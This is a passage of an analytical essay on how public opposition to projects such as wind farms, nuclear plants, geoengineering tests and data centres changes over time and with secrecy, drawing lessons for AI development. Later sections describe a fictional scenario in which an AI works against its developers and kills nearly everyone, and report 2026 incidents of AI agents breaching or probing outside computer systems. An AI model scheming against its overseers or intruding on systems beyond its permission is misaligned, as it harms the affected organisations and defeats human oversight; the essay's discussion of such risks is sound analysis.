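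*Change in public attitudes towards a Cornish wind farm* (Eltham, Harrison and Allen, 2008) describes both surveys and adds a longer one. In June 2006 the researchers called at every house in St Newlyn East, a village with a view of the Carland Cross wind farm across a valley, and interviewed 100 people who had lived there since before the wind farm was built. 74% said they had approved of the proposal in 1991, and 82% approved of the wind farm in 2006. Objectors fell from 14% to 6%. The share who found the turbines attractive rose from 6% to 40%, which looks more like people getting used to them than testing a fear against experience. On noise, three-quarters had not changed their minds, 14% thought it quieter than they had expected and 11% thought it worse.

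Those 1991 opinions are memories, though. Eltham and colleagues hoped to check them against old newspapers but found very few residents' views there. Residents who grew to like the turbines may have forgotten that they once objected, which would hide some of the improvement. On the other hand, any residents who moved away because they hated the turbines were not surveyed, which would exaggerate it. The net change in approval was also only eight people out of 100.

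Local support for a project can recover from its dip without anyone changing their mind, because the people who move in later may view the project more favourably. *Attitudes of U.S. Wind Turbine Neighbors*, by Hoen, Firestone and colleagues, reports a 2016 survey of 1,705 Americans living within 8 km of a modern turbine. After weighting to represent all such residents, 57% felt positive or very positive about their local project and 8% felt negative or very negative. Around half had moved in after construction. These newcomers were about 0.3 points more favourable, on a five-point scale, than otherwise similar people who already lived there, presumably because people who dislike turbines tend not to buy houses near them.

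People cannot move away from AI in this sense. The nearest equivalent would be a generation growing up with it, which takes longer than two years.

### Where people did not come round

Support for a project does not always recover after it is built. Groth and Vogt (2014), in *Residents' perceptions of wind turbines*, studied two townships in Huron County, Michigan, where wind farms began operating in 2008. According to Mills, Bessette and Smith, in *Exploring landowners' post-construction changes in perceptions of wind energy in Michigan*, 20% of those residents had become more positive since construction, 29% had become more negative, and 51% had not changed. Groth and Vogt reported that worries about noise, the price of electricity and the turbines' long-term effects persisted for years.

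These figures seem to come from the survey in Groth's earlier thesis, *Wind Farm Development* (2011), which included two neighbouring townships without turbines. In 2010 and early 2011, Groth asked people what they thought of wind farms at the time and what they had thought before the county had any. The averages below are on a scale from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive).

| Township | Situation at the time of the survey | Before | Now |
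|---|---|---|---|
| Oliver | Turbines since 2008 | 3.63 | 3.84 |
| Bingham | Turbines since 2008 | 3.55 | 3.31 |
| Rubicon | No turbines, but a proposal to allow them | 3.57 | 3.19 |
| Sand Beach | No turbines | 3.72 | 3.58 |

Support fell most in Rubicon, where residents had no turbines to get used to. In November 2010 its voters were deciding whether to allow wind farms there, which is the stage where the U-curve puts the low point. Rubicon residents who had been to public meetings about wind energy were also much less supportive than those who had not, a difference that Groth did not find in the other townships. The meetings may have put people off, or people who were already opposed may have been more likely to attend. Either way, an official who judged the township by the people at the meetings would have expected the proposal to fail, even though 53% of the Rubicon voters eligible to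 decide were in favour.

The difference between Oliver and Bingham is harder to explain by project stage, because both townships had lived with turbines for the same length of time. One resident attributed it to the developers. In Oliver the company "laid out everything in front of the people", while in Bingham it signed up landowners before going public. This explanation comes from one of eleven interviews, and the two townships may differ in many other ways, but a larger study in the same state is consistent with it.

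Mills and colleagues surveyed 520 Michigan landowners twice, in 2014 and 2016, after nearby turbines had started operating. They asked for views on ten statements, such as that turbines create jobs or harm people's health. They also asked how fair the planning had been, including whether residents had had a chance to contribute, whether the developer had been open, and whether it had kept its promises. In a later talk, *Predicting who will oppose a project*, Mills (2019) explained that between 35% and 55% of people changed their opinion on a given statement. On most statements, about as many people moved in one direction as the other, so the averages didn't show how many had changed their minds. People who thought the planning had been fair became more positive on three of the statements, and those who thought it unfair became more negative on six.

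This does not fit well with the idea that opposition fades as people get used to a project, since both groups should then have mellowed. The panel shows that people can go on getting angrier at something they have lived beside for years. It began too late to show whether there was a dip before construction.

It is less certain that unfair planning caused the anger. Someone who hates the turbines may later decide that the process was rigged. Hoen and colleagues found a gap of more than two points, on their five-point scale, between people who thought the planning very fair and those who thought it not at all fair. The gap shrank to about 0.9 when they also allowed for people's general views on wind power and on how the turbines looked. Some of the apparent effect of fairness probably reflects dislike of the turbines, but the remaining gap is still substantial.

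Bad feeling can also carry over to the next project. Mills warned in the University of Michigan's *Perceptions play big role in how residents feel about wind energy* (2019) that what developers and officials do during planning may affect later wind projects in the same community. The same could happen to a company that releases a new AI model to the same public every few months.

### Two finished reactors that never opened

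In all this research, wind farms that people resented were still built. A developer who fears being stopped has more reason to worry about cases where projects were stopped even after they were completed.

Austria began building a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf in 1972. A national movement against it formed only in the mid-1970s, several years into construction. In 1976 the government began a series of public debates between experts for and against nuclear power, hoping to reassure people. The debates also gave opponents from different parts of the country a platform and a reason to organise. By 1978 the plant was finished. The conservative opposition in parliament would not share responsibility for switching it on, so Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, who wanted the plant, called a referendum on whether to open it.

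On 5 November 1978, voters rejected starting the reactor by 50.5% to 49.5%, a margin of about 30,000 votes out of more than three million. Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave his political opponents a reason to vote no whatever they thought of nuclear power. That could easily have decided such a close vote. Parliament banned nuclear power generation the following month. Kreisky stayed on and won the next election.

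The Long Island Lighting Company planned its Shoreham nuclear plant, in Suffolk County, New York, in the 1960s and received a construction permit in 1973, after opponents had drawn out the hearings. Public opposition grew much larger after the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. That June, around 15,000 people demonstrated at the site, and police arrested about 600. The accident also led federal regulators to require, from 1980, a workable plan for evacuating the surrounding area before they would license a reactor to operate.

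That gave local politicians power over a plant that was mostly built. In February 1983 the Suffolk County legislature concluded that nobody could safely evacuate that part of Long Island, and Governor Mario Cuomo refused to approve an evacuation plan without the county. The company finished the plant anyway and tested it at up to 5% power. The Chernobyl accident followed in 1986. Federal regulators eventually changed their rules so that a company could proceed without local cooperation, and granted Shoreham a full licence in April 1989. By then the company had agreed to hand the plant to the state for a dollar, in return for higher electricity rates to cover most of its losses. Shoreham had cost around $6 billion and never sold electricity commercially.

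So the county and the governor could delay the plant but not legally veto it. The state also controlled what the company could charge its customers, and Seabrook, a reactor on the New Hampshire coast, shows how much that mattered. Seabrook's evacuation zone reached into Massachusetts, where Governor Michael Dukakis refused to take part in planning, much as Cuomo had. Opponents could point to the same accidents and to a crowded beach nearby. The dispute helped to bankrupt the plant's main owner in 1988, but Massachusetts could not offer to rescue that owner in exchange for abandoning the plant, and Seabrook opened in 1990.

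### Two projects that went ahead

*Cassini*, a spacecraft bound for Saturn, carried about 33 kg of plutonium to generate its electricity. Congress had approved the mission in 1989, and NASA published its environmental assessment in 1995, but the campaign against it peaked in the weeks before the launch in October 1997. Opponents feared that the rocket would explode, or that *Cassini* would burn up in the atmosphere when it swung back past Earth in 1999 to gain speed. They could cite *Mars 96*, a Russian probe that had fallen back to Earth in November 1996 with a small amount of plutonium on board.

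Because Cassini carried plutonium, its launch needed the White House's approval, which came less than two weeks beforehand. Hundreds of protesters gathered at Cape Canaveral. A federal court in Hawaii refused to intervene, and the spacecraft left on 15 October 1997. It passed Earth safely in August 1999 and went on to orbit Saturn for thirteen years. By then the argument was over because the plutonium was no longer near the people who had worried about it, and familiarity had little to do with it.

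The Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring for smashing particles together beneath the French–Swiss border, took even longer to go from approval to start-up. CERN, the European laboratory that runs it, approved the machine in 1994. In March 2008, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop work on it, arguing that the collisions might create a black hole or some other object that would destroy the Earth. Another group went to the European Court of Human Rights that August, two weeks before the start-up, but the court refused to issue an emergency order. CERN sent the first beam round the ring on 10 September.

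The Hawaii court dismissed the case on 26 September, after the collider had started, because the American contribution was too small to give the court authority over the project. It did not have to decide whether the collider was safe. An electrical fault had already damaged some of the magnets, which put the collider out of action for over a year, longer than any opponent had delayed it.

### Who could still say no

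Opposition intensified late in all of these cases. But the cases are famous because people fought the projects near completion, so they are not evidence that opposition typically peaks late. They are more useful for examining what opponents needed when they waited that long to act.

| Project | Who still had a decision to make | Accident elsewhere | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zwentendorf | Austrian voters | None as prominent as Three Mile Island | Never started |
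| Shoreham | Federal regulators, with the county and state able to obstruct | Three Mile Island, Chernobyl | Tested, then abandoned |
| Seabrook | Federal regulators, with a neighbouring state able to obstruct | Three Mile Island, Chernobyl | Opened in 1990 |
| *Cassini* | The White House, and a court | *Mars 96* | Launched in 1997 |
| Large Hadron Collider | Courts in the United States and Europe | None | Started in 2008 |

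A late legal decision seems necessary to stop a finished project, since public anger alone never did so in these cases. It is not sufficient, because *Cassini* also required a formal late decision. The White House made that decision, and it had little to fear from the protesters and would have been cancelling its own government's mission. In Austria, the people who were uneasy about the reactor decided the matter themselves, and in Suffolk County their elected representatives delayed the project for years. Courts were less useful to opponents because they usually consider whether officials followed the rules and whether the case belongs before them at all. Opponents who arrive six months before the start have to hope that someone has broken a rule.

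A decision that could stop a project can also arise late, even if none was expected at the start. Kreisky could have tried to start Zwentendorf without a referendum, and Shoreham received its construction permit years before evacuation became such an obstacle. A developer who confirms that no one has the power to stop its project today may find that someone does later.

Whether a project is stopped depends less on an accident than on the decision the project still faces. Austrian voters rejected Zwentendorf almost five months before Three Mile Island, while *Cassini* launched eleven months after *Mars 96* failed. Three Mile Island helped Shoreham's opponents both by frightening people and by leading to the evacuation rule. Without that rule, the fear might have produced a large demonstration without keeping the plant from operating.

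Opposition can also be strongest far from a project's site. In Austria, the strongest vote against the Zwentendorf reactor came from Vorarlberg, at the far end of the country, where more than 80% voted no. People there had less to fear from the reactor than almost anyone in Austria, but they had already organised against a plan for a nuclear plant just across the Swiss border. *Cassini* and the collider also had sites where protesters could stand at the gate, but the feared harm would have fallen on people all over the world, and no county legislature could claim to represent them.

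Having a particular place to defend seems to help opponents mainly when the danger and the decision are both local. The place also shapes what people object to. Mills compared 69 wind farms around the Great Lakes, using experts' ratings of how contentious each had been. There was more contention where people live for the scenery and recreation than where they farm. Those residents were defending the view from their own homes, and it is hard to object in the same way to an AI model running in a building several states away.

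### How much of this applies to AI

Opponents of AI can already point to an accident elsewhere, or something close to one, in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. They can also oppose data centres locally, but a county that refuses one may not stop the model from running somewhere else, whereas the Shoreham reactor could run only at its own site. As of early December 2026, nobody had the power under American federal law to decide whether a company could train or release an advanced model. The Sanders and Casar bills would create that power. These cases suggest that it would help late opponents more than further alarm would, provided that the people deciding had some reason to listen to them.

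The Zwentendorf and Shoreham nuclear plants were finished but not yet entrenched in Collingridge's sense. Their owners lost a great deal of money, but no town had come to rely on their electricity. Opponents had years in which they could see that the reactor was built but not running. The gap between finishing a project and depending on it may be much shorter for an AI company, which can use a new model in its own research as soon as training ends and offer it to existing customers soon afterwards.

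The last part of the U-curve, where support recovers after a project is completed, applies least well to AI. Russell and Firestone (2021) found that emotions generally predicted attitudes better among people living near planned wind farms, while beliefs about such things as property values became more important among people living near operating ones. This is consistent with experience giving people facts to replace their feelings. A resident who dreads the noise can find out how loud the turbine is once it starts. If it is noisy, she can complain, move, or campaign to have it switched off.

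Someone who thinks a superintelligent machine might kill everyone cannot test her fear in the same way, by waiting to see what happens. If the fear is justified, she will not be alive to report in a later survey that her attitude has worsened. Telling her that people generally come to accept a project after start-up therefore gives her no reason to let the machine start. Opposition from people like her should be expected to rise until completion, because they believe objecting afterwards would achieve nothing.

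CERN had a good answer to this problem that did not depend on running the collider first. Cosmic rays have been striking the Earth and other bodies for billions of years, some of them at higher energies than the collider could reach, and the planet is still here. There is no comparable record for superintelligent machines.

A developer could instead point to the sequence of AI models. Each is only somewhat more capable than the last, and the public has lived with the earlier ones, which did not end the world. This is some evidence of safety, and it may well reassure people, since those who use a chatbot every day probably find it hard to be terrified of the next version. But the wind farm's neighbours became familiar with the same turbines they had worried about, while users of today's models are becoming familiar with a predecessor of the system that safety advocates fear. The two sides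 disagree about whether the predecessor's good behaviour is evidence of how its successor will behave. If people relax anyway, public support recovers as the developer hoped, and safety advocates lose their audience at about the time they think they need it.

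## What happens when disclosure comes late

People can only object to a project, or get used to it, once they know it exists, so a developer who says nothing postpones both. Yudkowsky's plan of 2000 relied on finishing the project before opposition formed. But people who find out late may object to the silence as well as to the project, in which case the developer faces more opposition than it would have at the start.

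### Dissent inside the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, was kept secret from the public until the bomb had destroyed Hiroshima. Before then, the objections came from people who had helped to build the bomb.

On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson, concluded that the United States should use the atomic bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), the physicist Arthur Compton told scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory about this conclusion, and a group led by James Franck formed a committee to study the question. On 11 June, in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), the group described themselves as a few citizens who knew of a grave danger "of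 which the rest of mankind is unaware".

Franck and colleagues thought secrecy could protect the United States for a few years at most, because physicists everywhere knew the basic science. They wanted the government to reveal the bomb by exploding it in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of other nations. They argued that a country that secretly prepared such a weapon and then suddenly used it would find it very hard to persuade anyone that it wanted to abolish such weapons. They also doubted that Americans who understood the bomb would approve of using it, since polls showed that the public disapproved of using poison gas.

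The report called for openness, but the scientists also argued that the government should keep quiet for longer if it thought an international agreement was impossible. Other countries would then join an arms race reluctantly, without knowing for certain that the bomb worked, and the United States could extend its lead.

The project's Scientific Panel disagreed, and on 21 June the Interim Committee again backed use without warning, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. On 17 July, the day after the first test explosion, the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues signed *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945). Szilard gave it to Compton, who sent it through Kenneth Nichols, an army officer, to General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, who held it until August. Stimson's assistant then filed it as secret, and according to the National Museum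 of Nuclear Science & History, neither Stimson nor President Truman ever saw it. An American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August, eight weeks after the Franck report and 20 days after the petition.

From the developer's viewpoint, secrecy worked. The scientists who dissented understood the bomb better than almost anyone, but they could only send their objections upward through people who wanted to use it. They also had very little time, because most of their organised dissent came after Germany's surrender in May, when the fear that had led many of them to join the project had gone and the bomb was nearly ready.

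The secrecy also caused little anger among Americans. A Gallup poll in August 1945 found that 85% approved of the bombings. Franck and colleagues seem to have misjudged the public, although respondents had just seen the war end and may have credited the bomb. Large movements against nuclear weapons came years later and mostly objected to radioactive fallout and the arms race. The scientists were more accurate about how long secrecy would hold back rivals. They had guessed that another country might need three or four years to overcome the American lead, and the Soviet Union, which had spies in the project, tested a bomb in August 1949.

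An AI company could not easily copy the Manhattan Project's secrecy. Wartime censorship and espionage laws protected the project, and the public expected its government to keep military secrets. There was also no landlord, planning board or licensing authority that could refuse it.

### Twenty minutes of spraying in Alameda

In spring 2024, researchers from the University of Washington tested a machine that sprayed tiny salt particles into the air from the USS *Hornet*, a retired aircraft carrier that is now a museum in Alameda, on San Francisco Bay. In larger numbers, such particles might cool the planet by making clouds over the sea reflect more sunlight, an idea called marine cloud brightening. The researchers worked with SilverLining, a group that advocates this kind of research, and SRI International, a scientific non-profit.

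The timeline below relies mainly on *Researchers quietly planned a major test to dim sunlight, records show* (Hiar, 2025), which drew on more than 400 internal documents.

| Date | Who knew what |
|---|---|
| 2021 | The team warns its donors about "public perception challenges" |
| 2023 | A funding proposal describes a later test over 3,900 square miles of ocean |
| August 2023 | Before a meeting with museum officials, someone on the team advises against "scaring them overly" |
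| December 2023 | A draft report tells donors that scientists at two federal agencies have the plan for the study |
| 26–28 March 2024 | The team sprays on three days |
| 2 April 2024 | Two newspapers watch the official launch, and the city learns of the test from the coverage |
| Early May 2024 | The city tells the team to stop |
| 5 June 2024 | The city council votes unanimously against resuming |
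| July 2025 | Journalists reveal the plan for the larger test |

Scientific American's *Geoengineering Test Quietly Launches Salt Crystals into Atmosphere* reported at the time that the organisers had kept quiet to avoid a public backlash. The test was not entirely secret, since museum visitors could watch the spraying. In November 2023 a communications strategist told the team not to mention Alameda to a visiting reporter from National Public Radio (NPR), but NPR later said that the researchers had discussed the study with the reporter anyway. Some of the silence may have been a mistake. Sarah Doherty, who leads the programme, told the council that the team believed it had met the regional permit rules and had wrongly assumed that the museum's arrangements with the city covered the test.

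The city could stop the experiment because it owned the site. In the City of Alameda's *City responds to questions* (2024), officials said the spraying violated the museum's lease. The city then hired experts, who found that the spraying posed "little to no risk" to people or wildlife, according to Alameda Post's *Council Votes Unanimously to End Climate Experiment*. The council still refused to approve the experiment. Councilmember Malia Vella said that even considering approval after the fact rewarded the lack of disclosure.

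The city might have voted the same way if it had been told a year earlier, and opponents would have had more time to organise, so secrecy may not have caused the opposition it was meant to avoid. Most of the people who spoke at the meeting were against the experiment. Nikki Reich, of the Center for International Environmental Law, objected to the whole field because, she said, nobody can test the effects of such technologies at full scale or undo them afterwards. Earlier notice would not have answered that objection. The mayor also said that the evidence had not persuaded her.

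The damage to the team's later plans is easier to trace. The team had hoped to borrow government ships and aircraft for the ocean test, which the public didn't yet know about. Nine days after the vote, Doherty wrote to colleagues that access to federal aircraft "isn't going to happen any time soon". When the larger plan came out a year later, the federal Environmental Protection Agency added a note to its website about an experiment "not previously disclosed to the public" (EPA, 2025). Even an ally, Michael Brune, said he had known nothing about the ocean test, though he lived in Alameda, advised one of the donors and had attended a demonstration of the sprayer.

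The university replied that team members had already discussed possible tests at sea in scientific papers. That is a fair answer to the charge that they hid their science, but mayors are unlikely to read such papers. Daniele Visioni, a climate scientist who thought the research itself was sound, distinguished between what the rules should have required of the team and what it would have been smart to do.

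### Data centres under non-disclosure agreements

Unlike Alameda's officials, who did not know about the cloud test, officials in Peculiar, a small city in Missouri, knew about a proposed data centre. But the developer, Diode Ventures, required them to sign non-disclosure agreements (NDAs). *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) found that these NDAs stopped elected representatives from sharing details of the project with residents.

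The mayor made the plan public in January 2024, as "Project Harper". Data Center Dynamics reported that it would cover 504 acres, cost $1.5 billion and have room for up to seven data centres. Residents had doubts early on, but the city's leaders expected economic benefits and changed the zoning code to allow data centres on light-industrial land, which angered residents further, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School. That summer the board of aldermen, the city's elected council, sent the question of rezoning the site back to the planning committee, which later split three to three. A week after the tie, 13 residents spoke against the project at a public hearing, and the aldermen voted unanimously to stop allowing data centres in the zone.

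The aldermen said the city's own staff had misled them, as Bassett reported in *Peculiar unanimously kills data center*. Whether or not the accusation was fair, it shows the risk of relying on officials to keep a project secret. When the public finds out, the people who were supposed to approve the project need someone to blame, and they can still vote against it.

NDAs like Peculiar's were common. In Virginia, 25 of the 31 localities with an existing, approved or proposed data centre had signed one, according to figures cited in AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Economic Development*. In Wisconsin, NDAs covered four of seven major projects, and some officials knew about them more than a year before the public did (Wisconsin Public Radio's *Lawmakers Move To Ban Data Center Gag Orders On Local Officials*, 2026). Elected officials in Louisiana signed at least 54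 NDAs.

Developers and the officials who sign NDAs say the agreements protect trade secrets and let them negotiate freely. A company that announces its interest in a piece of land may well drive up the price or attract a competitor. Critics quoted in Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) reply that the company learns what each county will offer while the counties learn little about each other's deals. Neither argument depends on preventing protest, so an NDA isn't necessarily a plan to keep the neighbours quiet.

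The nondisclosure agreements have themselves become something to campaign against. Residents who have no view on cooling systems or power lines can easily understand that their mayor agreed to keep something from them. Miller (2026) reported in *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success* that by 21 August 2026 lawmakers in more than a dozen states had introduced bills to restrict the agreements, though business groups had resisted and only Delaware's legislature had passed one.

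Pi and colleagues describe another case in which secrecy gave opponents a legal argument, though it also delayed them by years. When people in Idaho challenged cuts to their care under Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, the state claimed that the formula behind the cuts was a trade secret. Unable to attack the formula, the plaintiffs argued that the state had denied them a fair chance to contest the decision. In 2017 they won a court order for a replacement, which the state still had not fully introduced when Pi and colleagues wrote.

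Openness might not have saved the project in Peculiar. In Pacific, another small Missouri city, a developer called Beltline Energy presented its plans for a $16 billion data centre before the formal review began, hoping to prevent bad feeling. Residents packed the meeting and "weren't persuaded", according to St. Louis Magazine's *Pacific residents push back on $16B data center*. People may oppose a 500-acre data centre next to their homes no matter how they are told about it.

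### SCoPEx, which published its plans

People often cite Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) as proof that openness fails. Its leaders, Frank Keutsch and David Keith, planned to release a small amount of reflective particles from a high-altitude balloon and measure how they behaved, to learn whether such particles could one day cool the Earth.

Frumkin and Peng reported that the idea dated from about 2014. The team published its plans in a peer-reviewed journal, and in 2019 Harvard set up an external committee to advise on whether and how the experiment should go ahead. On the Keutsch Group's website, the researchers claimed "an unprecedented level of transparency". They announced a first flight for June 2021 from Kiruna in northern Sweden, to test the balloon's equipment without releasing any particles. They said they would not fly without the committee's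 approval.

Kiruna is on the land of the Sámi, an Indigenous people of northern Europe. According to *Dimming the midnight sun?* (2023), the Sámi heard about the flight from the Indigenous Environmental Network, which belonged to a campaign against geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate). Nobody from Harvard had consulted them. The Saami Council and Swedish environmental organisations called for the flight's cancellation in the *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights*. The council objected to the technology, which it said risked catastrophe, and to the lack of consultation.

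The advisory committee recommended suspending test flights in Sweden until the public there could take part in a proper discussion, and the flight did not happen. More than 30 Indigenous organisations then signed another letter asking Harvard to scrap the project entirely. Shaw and Stock wrote in *An Update on SCoPEx* that the team suspended work in August 2023 and that Keutsch announced in March 2024 that he was no longer pursuing the experiment. Opposition may not fully explain why it ended, since Keutsch said it was time to focus on other research and a former co-chair's university mentioned "a variety of reasons".

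Harvard disclosed a great deal about SCoPEx, but the disclosure didn't reach the people living near the launch site at Kiruna. Anyone who followed geoengineering research could have read about the project for years, while local residents learned of it from campaigners who already opposed it. Yudkowsky had described this risk for his own group in 2000, warning that if it didn't spread its idea, someone else would.

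One of the project's lead investigators concluded that if the team did this again, "we won't be open in the same way". Louise Bedsworth, who had chaired the advisory committee, quotes him with alarm in Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee*. She feared that other researchers would also become more secretive after Kiruna and Alameda.

### Consulting people before the design is fixed

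Many critics of these projects recommend "upstream engagement", which means consulting the public before developers settle a technology's design. It is one response to the Collingridge dilemma, because the design can still be changed at that stage.

Sikina Jinnah, a political scientist who co-chaired the SCoPEx committee, thinks consultation should change as a project develops. At first, researchers introduce the idea and ask for reactions. As an outdoor test gets closer, they should work more and more with the people it would affect, she told UC Santa Cruz. The committee advised researchers to start consulting as early as possible, include social scientists on the team, avoid assuming what will worry people, and have a plan for responding to what they say.

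The best evidence in favour comes from the Great Barrier Reef, where Australian researchers tested cloud brightening with technology much like Alameda's. They did so after obtaining consent from the local Indigenous organisation, the Manduburra, and one of its observers took part. *Dimming the midnight sun?* contrasts this test with a less intrusive flight at Kiruna that did not go ahead. But the reef's corals are visibly suffering from warm seas, so people there may have been readier than people in Sweden to try something.

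Consent can also be harder to obtain than it looks, because one representative's approval does not necessarily mean the community was consulted. In Haida Gwaii, an archipelago off western Canada, one of two Indigenous band councils approved a project that added nutrients to the ocean. The other did not, and many Haida people thought the people behind the project had acted in bad faith.

Keith raises a more basic objection. He told a think tank in 2025 that if controversial research needs large-scale consensus before it starts, then "we don't research topics". He is probably right about consensus, but upstream engagement requires only that what people say can change the plan. A team could ask for a community's views, move its site or drop part of the experiment in response, and still proceed over some objections.

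Developers also have a reason to hesitate before consulting early, because it gives opponents an early chance to stop the project. According to *Dimming the midnight sun?*, Indigenous peoples have learned that stopping a project early is often their only chance, because the money already spent later becomes an argument for continuing. They therefore say no when in doubt. This is sensible, since developers have often "consulted" them about decisions already made. But a developer who asks early and honestly may be refused by people who would have grudgingly tolerated the finished project.

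SCoPEx isn't evidence of whether upstream engagement works, because no upstream engagement took place. Bedsworth writes that the advisory committee came several years after the project began, so it couldn't influence the early choices and outsiders saw it as an afterthought. The committee's plans for engagement in Sweden were also never carried out. Publishing plans in the hope that this would count as consultation is the approach that failed. The Sámi's complaint resembles that of the Michigan landowners who thought nearby wind farms had been planned unfairly.

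### Training AGI in secret

AI companies have a stronger motive for secrecy than any of these scientists had, because competitors would like to know what they are doing. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI Futures forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, argued against secrecy in *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He expects that, by default, the first company to build AGI will keep it secret for some months while using it to speed up its own research. Only a few teams, the company's leaders and perhaps some government officials would know how capable it was.

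One danger is that the company will lose control of the system. A few people, working in a hurry, would have to judge whether the AI was trustworthy, and even fewer would decide which of their worries to act on. Hundreds of outside experts who might notice a mistake would not know there was anything to check. The other danger is that the company keeps control but its leaders, or the officials who work with them, use the AI to gain power over everyone else, who would find out too late to object.

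Kokotajlo had once believed the reverse, that openness would intensify the race to build AGI and that the winner might then be whoever cut the most corners on safety or was most willing to use AGI to seize power. That worry still applies, because a company that reveals its progress shows competitors what is possible, much as an atomic demonstration would have shown the Soviet Union that the bomb worked. His later view seems right if the companies are already racing and secrecy mainly excludes the people who could slow them down. It is less convincing if one careful company is far ahead and would use its lead to be safe. But outsiders cannot tell which situation they are in while the company says nothing.

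The Manhattan Project is evidence for one of Kokotajlo's points. Insiders noticed a problem and put their objections in writing, but the objections had to pass through Groves, who directed the project. Thoughtful insiders are a weak safeguard in a secret project if its leaders decide who hears from them.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional forecast written month by month, describes a leak that bypasses a company's leadership. Researchers at the invented company, OpenBrain, find signs that their most advanced AI, Agent-4, is working against them. In October 2027 somebody leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. The public had not known how capable the system was. Protests and congressional inquiries follow, foreign governments demand a pause, and the White House puts officials on a committee that oversees the company. The committee must then decide whether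 to keep using Agent-4. In one ending the committee keeps using it, and the AIs eventually kill nearly everyone. In the other the committee slows down, brings in outside researchers and keeps control.

The scenario's events are invented, so they aren't evidence that a leak would have these effects. In the story, the leak gives people outside the company a say through the government, but the decision still belongs to about ten people who have known about Agent-4 for weeks or months. The public outcry only affects how they vote. A company that feared disclosure could read the same story as a reason to guard its memos better.

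Kokotajlo would prefer not to depend on leaks. In a 2024 article for *TIME*, he and the policy writer Dean Ball proposed that companies disclose what their unreleased systems can do, publish the goals they train those systems towards and their arguments that the systems are safe, and accept legal protection for whistleblowers.

### How long the laboratories took in 2026

In 2026, AI agents from leading laboratories got into, or tried to get into, other organizations' computer systems. These cases show how quickly laboratories told outsiders when something had gone wrong, though none involved hiding a finished AGI. Anthropic announced its breaches itself, the Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The Associated Press covered the probing of government websites by OpenAI's agents in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest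 Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026).

| Outside system | When it happened | First disclosure | Who disclosed first | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three organisations, in Anthropic's tests | From April | 30 July | Anthropic | 13 to 17 weeks for an April breach |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | 10 September, to the government | The laboratory | 12 weeks |
| Hugging Face, by OpenAI's agents | 11–13 July | 16 July | Hugging Face | 3 to 5 days |
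| US government websites, which OpenAI's agents probed | Summer | By 25 September | OpenAI | Uncertain |

Only the victim, Hugging Face, disclosed the attack quickly, telling the public on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and published a full technical report on 26 August, more than five weeks later.

A laboratory may report late because it took weeks to notice what its agents had done, or because it noticed and said nothing. The delay before 20 July in the Hugging Face case was of the first kind. Anthropic may not have known about its breaches in April either, because they happened in tests it had set up wrongly. A legal deadline for reporting would shorten the second kind of delay, but only better monitoring would shorten the first. In the Medicare portal case, one cannot tell from the 12 weeks between entry and report how long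 the laboratory had known.

The Hugging Face breach also attracted the most scrutiny. METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, published reports on the same day as OpenAI's. Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry in September. On 30 September, an official confirmed to Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Axios reported that the FTC investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so the disclosure cannot have prompted it.

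The slower disclosures don't appear to have caused more trouble than the Hugging Face attack, though we would expect them to if delay were what made people angry. The attack was also larger and had a well-known victim that was free to speak, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of delay alone. It does suggest that a laboratory cannot count on choosing when the news comes out, because whoever owns the other computer may notice first.

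### The secrets nobody found

These cases cannot show how often secrecy succeeds. We know about Alameda and Peculiar because the secret came out while the projects could still be stopped. If a company quietly finished a similar project and nobody asked how it was done, no journalist would have requested records and no researcher would have written a case study.

We cannot tell from the known cases how often secrecy fails, because projects that stay secret until they finish may never be counted. Suppose that 100 developers keep their projects quiet. Seventy finish unnoticed, while outsiders discover the other 30 before completion and stop 20 of them. Someone who studied only the known cases would conclude that secrecy fails two times out of three, when it failed one time in five. These numbers are invented and could just as easily be worse for secrecy. We know that the Manhattan Project's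 secrecy succeeded only because its owners announced the result. Pi and colleagues acknowledge a similar bias in their collection of 43 disputes over AI, which leans towards those that attracted public attention.

The same is true of the 2026 incidents. The table leaves out intrusions that neither the laboratory nor the victim has noticed, and those that both have kept to themselves. These would have the longest delays, so the typical delay is probably longer than in the known cases.

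Some open projects also succeed without attracting much attention. A team that consults its neighbours, changes its plans a little and finishes on time rarely makes the news, which may be why far more people have heard of SCoPEx than of the Manduburra's observer on the Great Barrier Reef. The famous failures therefore make both approaches look riskier than they are, and nobody knows by how much.

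Data centres offer the best chance of finding out whether NDAs help developers complete projects, because records requests can reveal NDAs both for projects that went ahead and for those that residents stopped. A researcher could take every proposal in a few states and compare completion rates and times for those with and without an NDA. Virginia alone would not be enough, because only six localities there had no NDA. The researcher would also have to allow for the possibility that developers ask for secrecy mainly where they expect opposition, which would make NDAs look less effective than they are.

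## Opposition to AI in the United States, 2023 to 2026

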